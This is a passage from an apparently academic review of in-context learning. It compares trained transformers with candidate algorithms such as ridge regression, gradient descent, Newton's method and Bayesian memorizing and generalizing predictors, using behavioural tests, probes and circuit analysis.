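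- Least squares chooses the weight with the smallest total squared error, w = Σxy / Σx².
- Ridge regression adds a penalty that pulls the weight towards zero, w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², then ridge with λ = σ²/τ² gives the posterior mean. It is then the ideal observer for squared error.
- Gradient descent starts with a weight of zero and improves it in steps. Each step adds η times the average of x(y − wx), where η is the step size.
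- Second-order methods also work in steps, but they use the curvature of the error, which here depends on Σx², to decide how far to move.
- The Bayesian answer for a finite set of training tasks averages the weights that occurred in training. Each one counts in proportion to exp(−Σ(y − wx)²/2σ²), the likelihood of the examples under that weight.

Suppose the prior and the noise each have a variance of 1, so λ is 1, and the prompt contains a single example. The last column of the table is for an observer that knows only two training tasks, with weights of −1 and 1.

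| Example | Least squares | Ridge | One gradient step of 0.5 | Two known tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.00 |
| x = 1, y = 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

When x is 1, ridge and the gradient step both give a weight of half of y, whatever y is, so no number of such examples could distinguish them. When x is 2, ridge moves closer to least squares and the gradient step overshoots it. Doubling y distinguishes the observer with two known tasks from the other candidates. It doubles the weights from least squares, ridge and gradient descent, but that observer can never give a weight above 1.

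Random inputs can also make two algorithms hard to tell apart. The squared length of a vector of 20 normally distributed numbers usually varies by only about a third around its average. After one example, a single gradient step of a well-chosen size is therefore fairly close to ridge regression on most prompts.

### Measuring the distance to each candidate

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the design that most later studies use. It drew 20 weights and all the inputs from normal distributions and added no noise. It then compared a transformer with least squares, the average output of the nearest examples, and a crude estimate that averages the products of x and y. Least squares is the best possible method for this task, so it served as both a candidate and the ideal observer.

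*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) defines two distances between a network and a candidate algorithm. The first is the average squared difference between their predictions. The second compares the candidate's weight vector with one fitted to the network's answers on many new inputs, given after the same examples. With eight weights and no noise, a 16-layer transformer was very close to least squares on both measures, with squared differences below 0.01. The other candidates were clearly further away.

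The most informative prompts had fewer than eight examples, because many weight vectors then fit perfectly. For example, with two weights, the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit the single example x = (1, 1), y = 2. Standard least squares software returns the shortest vector, (1, 1), and ridge regression approaches the same answer as the noise approaches zero. The network's predictions also matched those of the shortest vector.

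Akyürek and colleagues then added noise. For every combination of noise variance σ² and prior variance τ² they tried, the ridge penalty that best described the network was the Bayesian one, σ²/τ². A network is much less likely to match the correct penalty by accident across many conditions than in just one.

On noiseless data, networks with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Least squares was optimal throughout, so the smaller networks were suboptimal in ways that resembled other known algorithms. But although gradient descent was the nearest candidate to the one-layer networks, they were not close to it in absolute terms.

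Trained networks can also be examined internally with small nonlinear probes. In one network, the probes recovered the vector Σxy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. This order makes sense, but it doesn't favour any one candidate, because ridge, least squares and gradient descent all use Σxy.

### Gradient descent or something faster?

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific mechanism. After one gradient step from zero, the prediction for a new input x′ is

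prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x′)

where N is the number of examples and xᵢ · x′ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. An attention head can compute this sum if its keys are the example inputs, its values are their outputs and its query is the new input. The head must also skip the usual step that makes the attention weights sum to one. Researchers call this simplified version linear attention.

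Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on noiseless problems with ten weights and ten examples. It performed as well as one gradient step with the best step size, and the two gave nearly identical predictions. The researchers then compared the trained weights with weights they had worked out by hand to perform a gradient step. After a simple rescaling, a network with weights halfway between the two sets performed as well as either.

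They also gave both methods inputs from a wider range than in training, and both became much worse by the same amount. Gradient descent should fail here because a step size tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones, as in the second row of the table. The shared failure supports the proposed mechanism, since least squares would have stayed exact.

This is strong evidence about the mechanism of that layer, but a single layer of linear attention can't do much else. Theoretical work by Mahankali and colleagues later showed that one gradient step is an optimal solution for such a layer. Trained networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to even out the curvature. For a five-layer network, this meant fitting ten extra parameters, and the simple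 test of averaging the trained and hand-built weights no longer worked.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that ordinary transformers are closer to a second-order method. Their main candidate was Iterative Newton, which avoids dividing by S = Σx² by improving an estimate M of 1/S:

new M = M × (2 − S × M)

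Suppose the only example is x = 2, y = 2, so S is 4 and the least-squares weight is 1. If M starts at 0.1, the weight M × Σxy is 0.64 after one round, 0.870 after two and 0.983 after three. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reaches exactly these values after two, four and eight steps. As with the counter and the error corrector for coin tosses, we can't tell from the answers which method produced them. The methods differ in how many steps they need, so Fu and colleagues compared steps with layers.

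Researchers tested a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 weights and up to 40 noiseless examples. For each layer, they trained a new output stage to turn that layer's activations into predictions, then found the number of steps at which each candidate algorithm's errors were most similar to those of the layer's predictions. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of these steps.

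A second experiment made the task harder for gradient descent by using inputs that varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. The directions changed with every prompt. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steep directions, which makes it very slow in the shallow ones. It needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer matched about 21 rounds of Newton's method, the same as with ordinary inputs.

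These results rule out the possibility that each layer takes one plain gradient step, but they don't establish that the network runs Newton's method. BFGS, another second-order method, also matched the layers' rate of progress, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates "some second-order method". They also note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic Newton's method and match its speed. Gradient descent and second-order methods may therefore differ less than their names suggest.

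Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k rounds of Newton's method. With 12 layers, their construction runs only four rounds, but their trained 12-layer network matched about 21, so it isn't using that construction.

Similar proofs exist for most of the candidates. Akyürek and colleagues showed how a transformer could compute ridge regression by adding one example at a time. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that two layers of linear attention can carry out one round of Newton's method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that approximates the least-squares formula directly, using the network's normalization step. The paper concludes that experimental evidence for gradient descent in trained networks remains unclear.

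A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), found that gradient descent needed four steps to perform about as well as this direct solution. The best-known way of building gradient descent into such a network needs three layers for two steps, so the two-layer network in the experiment seems too small to run four. A construction that needs fewer layers per step might still fit, though.

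### When a network misses its training optimum

The studies described so far drew new weights for every prompt, so the best predictor was the same for training tasks and new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained only on a fixed set of tasks, each with its own weight vector, which made the two best predictors differ. For prompts from the training tasks, the best predictor averages the known weight vectors according to their posterior probabilities. For new tasks drawn from the same bell curve, it is ridge regression.

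Each task had eight weights, prompts had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the finite-task predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased further, its predictions approached those of ridge much faster than the finite-task predictor's did. This improved its predictions on new tasks but made its training loss higher than necessary.

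Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training prompts without adding tasks, so the network saw each task more often. With between about 1,000 and 16,000 tasks, the extra training moved the network closer to its training optimum, as one would expect. With 32,768 or more, it moved the network closer to ridge instead. At 32,768 tasks, the network had already seen each task about 3,900 times in the standard training run.

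This departure is more informative than a match would have been, because the training objective favours a match whatever the mechanism. The objective can't explain why a network would learn a worse predictor, so the explanation has to involve what the architecture can represent or which solutions training reaches easily.

The departure also ruled out an algorithm that stores the training tasks and averages over them, which would have done badly on new tasks even with 32,768 stored. Raventós and colleagues then tested whether the network had stored the tasks imprecisely, which would blur each one into a small cloud of similar tasks. They gave the finite-task predictor a prior made of such clouds, with their width chosen to work as well as possible on new tasks, but the network still did better than this predictor.

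Another test used new tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks failed on these just as the finite-task predictor did. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge.

When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, networks trained on enough tasks approached the best predictor for that distribution. The networks had evidently learned the general pattern behind their training tasks, rather than simply having a built-in preference for ridge regression. These results don't show how the networks compute their answers, since ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty, can be solved by a formula, by gradient descent or by Newton's method.

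"Non-Bayesian" in the title means that the network isn't Bayesian with respect to the tasks it trained on. Ridge regression is still Bayesian for a Gaussian prior, and the complete class theorems suggest that most sensible predictors will be Bayesian for some prior. The comparison was useful because it showed which prior the network's behaviour implied, and that this prior was not the one that would have minimized its training loss.

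### Predicting the mixture from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, set out to explain why networks end up at one optimum or the other. They call the finite-task predictor "memorizing" and the predictor for the underlying distribution "generalizing". Their model treats a network's output as a weighted average of the two. The weights depend on how long the network has trained and on how many tasks it has seen:

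log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training. ΔL is the difference between the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, where the memorizing predictor nearly always has the lower loss. ΔK is the extra complexity of the memorizing predictor, which has to include a description of every task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data as far as they could, then raised each estimate to a fitted power, β, before taking the difference.

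For example, suppose α is 0.5, the loss term is 2 and the complexity term is 4. The log odds are −2, so memorizing gets a weight of 0.12. Four times as much training doubles the loss term and makes the weights equal. Sixteen times as much raises the memorizing weight to 0.98. A network can therefore generalize early in training and lose this ability later. Adding tasks increases the complexity term, which delays the shift to memorizing.

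The researchers tested the model on networks trained for regression, classification, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. For each set-up, they fitted only α, β and γ, using some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs. The fitted model also predicted the outputs of other checkpoints. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorization takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

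Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on enough tasks kept approaching ridge regression, even when they trained small networks for four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula instead implies that networks drift slowly towards memorizing over very long training, and they observed this drift in the urn task even when the number of tasks was high. The two findings may be compatible, because the formula allows the drift to take longer than any practical training run.

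The fit is impressive for a model with only three parameters. But the model predicts outputs without using the network's weights, so it doesn't show that the network contains two separate predictors and blends their answers. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it only on prompts from the training tasks, and they describe their measure of complexity as a crucial limitation. They also chose tasks in which two predictors explain most of the behaviour, whereas networks trained on Markov chains have shown at least four strategies. The two predictors may also fail to describe the network that Aswadi and colleagues trained on eight lines, since its implied beliefs about new lines matched neither.

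### Tests outside the training range

If a network performs least squares, it should keep doing so on larger numbers. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested this with noiseless polynomials. For straight lines, y = a + bx, they trained a 12-layer transformer on values of a and b between −1 and 1, then tested it on wider ranges. Two examples determine a line, so least squares is exact on every range.

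The table compares their results with two simple alternatives. One fits the best line with a and b between −1 and 1. The other always outputs zero.

| Range of a and b in the test | Transformer's mean squared error | Least squares | Best line with a and b between −1 and 1 | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
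| −5 to 5 | 4.3 | 0 | 5.7 | 11 |
| −10 to 10 | 27 | 0 | 32 | 44 |

The transformer is clearly not performing least squares in general, although the two were indistinguishable within the training range. A related test rules out several candidates at once. Multiplying every y in the prompt by a constant should multiply the prediction by the same constant under least squares, ridge with a fixed penalty, and gradient descent from zero. The transformer's predictions grew much more slowly than the y values.

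These failures are weaker evidence against Bayesian inference. A Bayesian observer with the training prior assigns no probability to values of a or b beyond 1. If it allows for a little noise, it chooses the best line within the training range, and its errors are close to those in the fourth column. The transformer's errors are similar in size, though somewhat smaller.

Two further results make this explanation less convincing. Naim and colleagues rescaled the outputs in each prompt before the network received them, then reversed the scaling afterwards. This should have brought most lines back within the range of the prior, but the network failed in the same way. They also left the examples unchanged and moved only the new input outside the training range. Any observer that assumes a straight line would extend it, but the transformer's predictions levelled off at fixed values.

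The final normalization step is part of the cause, because it limits the size of the vector from which the network reads its answer. But a network trained without that step failed in much the same way, with an error of 36 on the widest range. Attention also became concentrated on very few positions. When the new input came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the first layer's attention was equivalent to an even spread over about 1.8 positions. Making attention more even didn't solve the problem, so concentrated attention can't be the whole explanation either.

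Some distribution shifts do less damage than others. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that under mild shifts, transformers approximated least squares and ridge regression better than simpler networks did. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) found that a linear-attention network tolerated several kinds of shift but failed when the input distribution changed, while larger, nonlinear transformers did better. Anyone claiming that a network performs regression should therefore specify the range of conditions over which it does.

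Another useful test is to change the task partway through a prompt. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. Predictions for the quadratic function got worse as the number of preceding linear examples increased. This interference is consistent with a Bayesian account, because every training prompt had used a single function, and an observer that expected each new prompt to do the same would also be misled.

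The effect of training order is harder to explain that way. Networks that trained on linear functions for the first half of training and quadratic functions for the second recovered fastest. Networks that trained on both in random order were the least robust, even though the two kinds appeared equally often. The ideal predictor for the whole training set doesn't depend on the order, so it can't explain the difference. Networks that finished on quadratic functions may have partly forgotten the linear ones.

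### What a list of candidates can miss

One candidate will always fit best, even when none of them is right. The one-layer networks that Akyürek and colleagues studied show why researchers should report how well the best candidate fits, as well as which one it is. Even a very good fit may hold only under the conditions tested, as it did when Naim and colleagues compared a transformer with least squares.

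Choosing a single best-matching algorithm can also be misleading when a network uses different methods at different times. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on prompts that switched between several sequences of vectors, each following its own hidden rule. A label showed which sequence was about to resume. The researchers considered whether the network used the label to recall the right rule, or ignored the label and worked out the rule from the latest vector.

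Neither explanation was complete. The network used the label for the first prediction after a switch, when it had no other information, and relied mostly on the latest vector after that. Daniels and colleagues found separate circuits for the first and second predictions by removing connections that each prediction didn't need. Because most predictions come later in a segment, a score averaged over all positions would have favoured the second explanation and hidden the other mechanism.

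Allowing mixtures solves this problem, but a mixture can fit many results that it doesn't explain. In the first table, the example x = 1, y = 4 gives a weight of 1 for the observer with two known tasks and 2 for ridge. If a network's answer implied a weight of 1.5, an equal mixture of the two would fit perfectly, but so would ridge alone with a penalty of 1.67. If the mixing proportions could change freely from prompt to prompt, the mixture could fit any answer between 1 and 2. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by making the proportions follow a formula. If the proportions are fixed, a second prompt can also distinguish the mixture from ridge alone. For x = 1, y = 8, the equal mixture gives a weight of 2.5 and ridge with the 1.67 penalty gives 3.

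## What do the internals of small networks add to the behavioural comparison?

Algorithms that make the same predictions may store different information. In the coin example, the counter stores only the numbers of heads and tosses, while the lookup table also stores their order. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, looked for such differences in LSTMs, which have a fixed-size memory. Ten of their 14 tasks, each 20 steps long, were prediction tasks, including the coin with a uniformly distributed bias. In the other four, the network chose repeatedly between two gambles with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent.

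Mikulik and colleagues compared the computations using a test from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if some function translates every state of the second into a state of the first, the translation still holds after each new input, and the outputs agree. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other. The researchers trained small networks to translate the states and measured the remaining errors.

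The Bayesian agent simulated the LSTMs well, but the LSTMs often failed to simulate the Bayesian agent accurately, likely because they retain information about the order of flips that the Bayesian agent discards. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the Bayesian agent the same counts but can leave an LSTM in two different states, and no function can map the Bayesian agent's single state to both.

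A network that predicts well is almost guaranteed to succeed in the first direction, from its states to the counts, because an optimal predictor must keep whatever its later predictions depend on. The coin's lookup table would pass in this direction but fail in the other, as the LSTMs often did. The counter and the error corrector would pass in both directions because their states translate into each other exactly, so even two-way simulation can't tell those algorithms apart.

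Untrained networks are another reason for caution, because in the gambling tasks an untrained LSTM's states often translated into the Bayesian agent's states about as well as a trained one's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network sends nearly every history to a different state, from which a flexible translator can work out the counts. They had limited the translator to the two to four directions in which the LSTM's state varied most, and optimal behaviour doesn't require the counts to appear there. But those directions already held at least 93% of the variation before training, so the limit excluded little of it.

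### Beliefs as points in a triangle

An ideal observer of a hidden Markov model has a posterior over the hidden states, called its belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. In a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from this process in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They then used linear regression, a simple kind of probe, to find the plane within its 64-dimensional activations that best matched the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in that plane, emerging gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among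 the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary data.

The picture is striking, but the network's predictions already contain most of it. Each symbol in Mess3 is most likely to follow from one particular hidden state. With one typical choice of settings, the best prediction is

p(symbol) = 0.26 + 0.22 × p(that symbol's hidden state)

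Anyone who knew this formula could turn a near-optimal network's output probabilities into beliefs and plot the fractal without looking inside it. The only additional finding from the regression is that the beliefs are arranged linearly in the activations.

A second process tests whether a network represents more than its next-symbol prediction. The process repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who knows its place in the cycle gives 0 and 1 equal probability before either random bit, but must tell the two positions apart to predict later symbols. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these states in the network with the distances between the correct beliefs and found an R² of 0.95. Comparing the network distances with the distances between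 next-symbol predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. The match with the correct beliefs required activations from all the layers, because no single layer contained the whole arrangement.

A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so it can predict optimally without keeping these distinctions in its latest activations. It doesn't need the linear arrangement either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task perfectly without one. The arrangement is therefore evidence about what training produces. It doesn't show how the network arrives at its beliefs, and Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test for Bayesian updating.

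### How attention builds the beliefs

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* took up that question with one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. A single attention layer can't run the forward algorithm, which needs each belief to compute the next. The researchers proposed that it instead starts from the long-run frequencies of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

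belief = p(state) + Σ [p(state | one earlier symbol) − p(state)]

A symbol's correction shrinks the further back the symbol appeared, because the hidden state may have changed since then. With the settings used above, the correction is multiplied by 0.55 at each step. Seeing one symbol raises the probability of its hidden state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. If the same symbol keeps appearing, the sum of corrections moves away from the exact answer.

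| Times the same symbol has appeared in a row | Exact belief in its hidden state | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Very many | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The trained networks followed this scheme closely. Attention weights hardly depended on which symbols had appeared, and they fell with distance at the predicted rate. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the correct one but was close to the one the sum of corrections predicts. The feed-forward block then transformed it into the correct fractal.

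The theory also predicted that networks with one attention head would fail on processes whose hidden state changes often enough. In these processes, evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later, so the corrections must alternate between positive and negative. A single head can't do this because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did learn these processes poorly, while networks with two heads used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

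Optimal prediction implies none of these details. A network that ran the forward algorithm could end with the same beliefs in its last layer, so a researcher who looked only there might have concluded that the transformer updates its beliefs step by step. The researchers explain attention more completely than the feed-forward block. They know the shape that block starts from and the shape it produces, but they haven't fully characterized the steps in between.

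### Four predictors for one task

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the most complete comparison of behaviour and internals. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains over ten symbols. Each chain has a transition matrix, a ten-by-ten table that gives the probability of each next symbol given the current one. They drew K of these matrices at random, fixed them, and generated each training sequence of up to 256 symbols from one of them.

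As in the regression experiments, a network can memorize the K tables and infer which one is in use, or it can generalize, here by estimating probabilities from the current sequence alone. Either strategy can use only the frequencies of single symbols, or also which symbols follow which, so there are four predictors.

The pair generalizer is the ideal observer for new chains. It predicts

p(next) = (times this symbol has followed the current one + 1) / (times any symbol has followed the current one + 10)

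This is the coin formula extended to ten outcomes and applied separately after each symbol. The single-state generalizer applies the same formula to overall frequencies and ignores the current symbol. The memorizers use

p(next) = Σ p(chain k | sequence) × p(next | current symbol, chain k)

and differ in whether they identify the chain from single symbols or from pairs. The pair memorizer is the ideal observer for the training chains, so the training objective favours it.

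Suppose there are only two symbols, A and B, and two training chains. One repeats the previous symbol 90% of the time and the other switches 90% of the time. The table gives each predictor's probability for B in two cases.

| Predictor | After ABABABABABA | After a long sequence, ending in A, from a new chain that switches 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalizer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
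| Single-state memorizer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pair generalizer | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Pair memorizer | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The pair memorizer does best on the chains it has memorized, but it wrongly identifies the new chain as the switching chain with certainty and never corrects the mistake.

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used mainly behavioural tests to find that transformers pass through phases resembling these four predictors. In one test, they shuffled sequences, which preserves how often each symbol occurs but breaks up adjacent pairs, so it should disrupt only networks that use those pairs. To detect memorization, they gave a network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of newly drawn chains.

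Park and colleagues also fitted a weighted mixture of the four predictors to each network's predictions. The fits were almost perfect, and the weights fitted on training chains also predicted how well the network would do on new chains, including when it would get worse on them. As with Wurgaft and colleagues' mixtures, though, a good fit doesn't show that the network contains separate mechanisms.

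Gibson and colleagues reproduced the phases by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network and each predictor, with equal weight on training chains and new ones. Early in training, nearly all networks were closest to the single-state generalizer. Networks trained on few chains then moved to the single-state memorizer and gradually to the pair memorizer. Networks trained on many chains switched abruptly to the pair generalizer. Those trained on an intermediate number made the same switch but later drifted towards the pair memorizer, losing their ability to handle new chains.

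The comparison is ambiguous early in training when there are many training chains. The network then resembles both single-state predictors, because both predictors give every symbol a probability close to 10%. Randomly drawn chains visit each symbol about 10% of the time, give or take three percentage points, so single-symbol frequencies carry little information. These frequencies also do little to identify one chain among hundreds, and an average over hundreds of random tables is nearly uniform. A low divergence from the single-state memorizer is therefore weak evidence here that the network has memorized anything.

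### Tracing the circuits

Gibson and colleagues first measured which positions each attention layer attends to. The first layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence in both single-state phases and concentrates on the previous symbol in both pair phases. The latter is almost inevitable, since a network can't use pairs unless some layer brings neighbouring symbols together. The second layer is more informative because its attention differs between the two pair phases. In the pair-generalizing phase, it attends to the positions just after earlier occurrences of the current symbol, while in the pair-memorizing phase it spreads its attention widely.

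These measurements distinguish the two pair phases but not the two single-state ones, so the researchers also traced the connections between components. They ablated connections one at a time, then switched off all but the important ones at once, and checked the result by adding and removing connections.

In an early network with 1,024 training chains, this method found a circuit that makes essentially no use of the current symbol. A single-state memorizer would need that symbol to pick a row of the chain's table, so this network was generalizing. In a network with 32 chains, the corresponding circuit combined the current symbol with the overall frequencies. Examining the circuits thus resolved a case in which the divergences were nearly the same.

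The circuit for pair generalization is an induction head, which researchers had already found in language models. Suppose the sequence is ABABABABABA. The first attention layer adds to each position a copy of the symbol before it, so every B position also holds a copy of A. The second attention layer compares the current symbol, A, with those copies and averages the symbols at the matching positions, which here are the five Bs. This average gives the frequency of each symbol after A, and the last feed-forward block turns these frequencies into the prediction. In the traced network, the information also passed through the first feed-forward block, which a standard induction head doesn't need.

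Pair memorization uses a different circuit. The first attention layer again collects the previous symbol, but the first feed-forward block then turns each pair of neighbours into a vector, λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The second feed-forward block, ψ, combines the average with the current symbol:

φ = average of λ(previous symbol, symbol) over the sequence

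prediction = ψ(current symbol, φ)

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector because it represents which chain generated the sequence. The feed-forward block that produces λ is essential because the code for a pair has to depend on the combination of symbols. If λ were the sum of one vector for each symbol in the pair, ABABABAB and AABBAABB would give nearly the same average, because both contain equal numbers of As and Bs.

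### Changing the task vector

To test this account, Gibson and colleagues took the second attention layer's output from a sequence generated by one chain and patched it into a sequence generated by a second chain. The network then predicted what would follow the current symbol in the second sequence according to the first chain's table. Like the patched prior in the lamp example, this intervention shows that the task vector determines which chain the network predicts from, which could not be established by measuring the network's ordinary outputs.

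The researchers also tested whether the vector encodes the posterior over chains or only how often each pair had occurred, which would leave the remaining computation to the last block. They trained linear probes for both and compared them with probes on vectors optimized for one purpose or the other. When there were few enough chains for the size of the network, its vectors were better suited to identifying the chain than vectors optimized for pair frequencies were. Its vectors were never better suited to recovering pair frequencies than vectors optimized for identifying the chain.

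This circuit could carry out Bayes' rule almost literally. For each pair of neighbours, λ could contain one score per training chain, equal to the log of the probability that chain gives the pair. Adding the scores over the sequence gives each chain's log-likelihood, which is the vote-counting that Jones and Love described, and the last block could convert the totals into a weighted average of the chains' predictions. However, the circuit averages the scores instead of adding them, so the network would also need the sequence's length to recover the totals. In the two-chain example, one switch gives the switching chain a posterior of 0.90 and ten switches make it nearly certain, but the average score is the same in both cases.

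The experiments don't show that λ contains such scores, because a learned mapping from the average to an answer would also pass the patching test. Late in each sequence, an ideal observer is nearly certain of the chain, so the patch mostly swaps one identified chain for another. Patching in vectors from short, ambiguous sequences would be a stricter test of whether the network weighs several chains by their probabilities.

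The circuit diagram is also less complete for pair-memorizing networks with 64 or 128 training chains. The traced connections alone did not reproduce these networks' predictions well, and adding a few more helped only slightly. The patch still worked, so the evidence for the task vector is stronger than the evidence for the exact connections around it, even without considering whether another circuit would fit equally well.

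### Why training favours one circuit

Two thresholds in the number of training chains separate memorizing from generalizing, the first at about 94 chains. Below it, networks go from single-state generalization straight to memorization, and above it they form an induction head. Near this threshold, networks that differ only in their random starting weights either memorize directly or form an induction head, with few in between.

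Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between two circuits. Whichever improves the predictions first reduces the remaining error, which leaves less pressure to develop the other. When they slowed the learning of previous-symbol attention to a tenth of its normal rate, without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by supplying the identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, because the tables for 94 chains contain about 8,500 independent probabilities and the network has roughly 90,000 weights.

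Above the second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, a network should keep generalizing however long it trains. This figure is an extrapolation. Between the two thresholds, networks generalize for a while and then start to memorize. The delay before they memorize grows with the number of chains, and the curve fitted to it goes to infinity near 7,000. A separate extrapolation, based on the fraction of chains that networks memorize, puts the threshold at about 5,000.

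The proposed cause is limited capacity. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the block that reads the task vector lowered the threshold about tenfold, while changing the block that encodes pairs made little difference. If regression networks have a similar limit, it could explain why Raventós and colleagues' networks kept generalizing when trained on enough tasks, while some of Wurgaft and colleagues' went back to memorizing.

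The induction head's sudden appearance also needs explaining. The first layer copies the previous symbol and the second layer looks for those copies, so neither step seems useful without the other. In a simplified transformer with no feed-forward blocks, Gibson and colleagues found that small statistical accidents start the process. For instance, a random ten-symbol chain returns to the same symbol after two steps about 10.8% of the time, not 10%, which slightly rewards attention to the previous symbol. When they removed this regularity, that attention grew more slowly at first, as their theory predicted. The theory's formula for how long the jump takes fails for the type of position encoding in their main network, so the theory explains that network only in outline.

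### One optimum, two circuits

The circuit that pools pairs into a task vector can also generalize. A vector with at least 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of the ten symbols, can hold the whole table of pair frequencies. The last block can then read the row for the current symbol, which gives the same frequencies that an induction head collects by matching.

Gibson and colleagues confirmed this in the stripped-down model, which always averages over the whole sequence and so can't form an induction head. With a large enough task vector and enough training chains, its loss approached that of the pair generalizer on both training chains and new ones. They also trained full transformers while forcing the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly. When the activations had at least about 100 dimensions, these networks went through all four phases, including pair generalization.

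We therefore can't tell which circuit a network uses from its close agreement with the pair generalizer. Nor can we tell whether a network generalizes just from knowing that it uses the task-vector circuit, because that circuit memorizes when there are few training chains and generalizes when there are many. But in these experiments, the second route to generalization appeared only where the researchers had made an induction head impossible. Their unrestricted networks used induction heads, so the result shows that the ambiguity is possible, but not how often it arises in ordinary training.

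Patching could distinguish the two circuits even when their predictions are identical. Suppose a researcher runs the network on a sequence from one chain that ends in A, but replaces the second attention layer's output with its output on a sequence from another chain that ends in B. If the network uses a task vector, the replacement describes the whole of the other chain, so the network should predict what follows A in that chain. If it uses an induction head, the head has already selected the symbols that followed B, so the network should predict what follows B.

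## Does a language model that acts like a Bayesian reason with beliefs?

Researchers rarely control a large language model's training data, so many have gone back to methods psychologists use on people, such as fitting observer models to answers and changing conditions in ways that should shift those answers.

### Psychophysics with language models

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine language models four estimation tasks: the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image or both. Each prompt included earlier trials from the same session, so a model could infer the range of the stimuli. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where possible.

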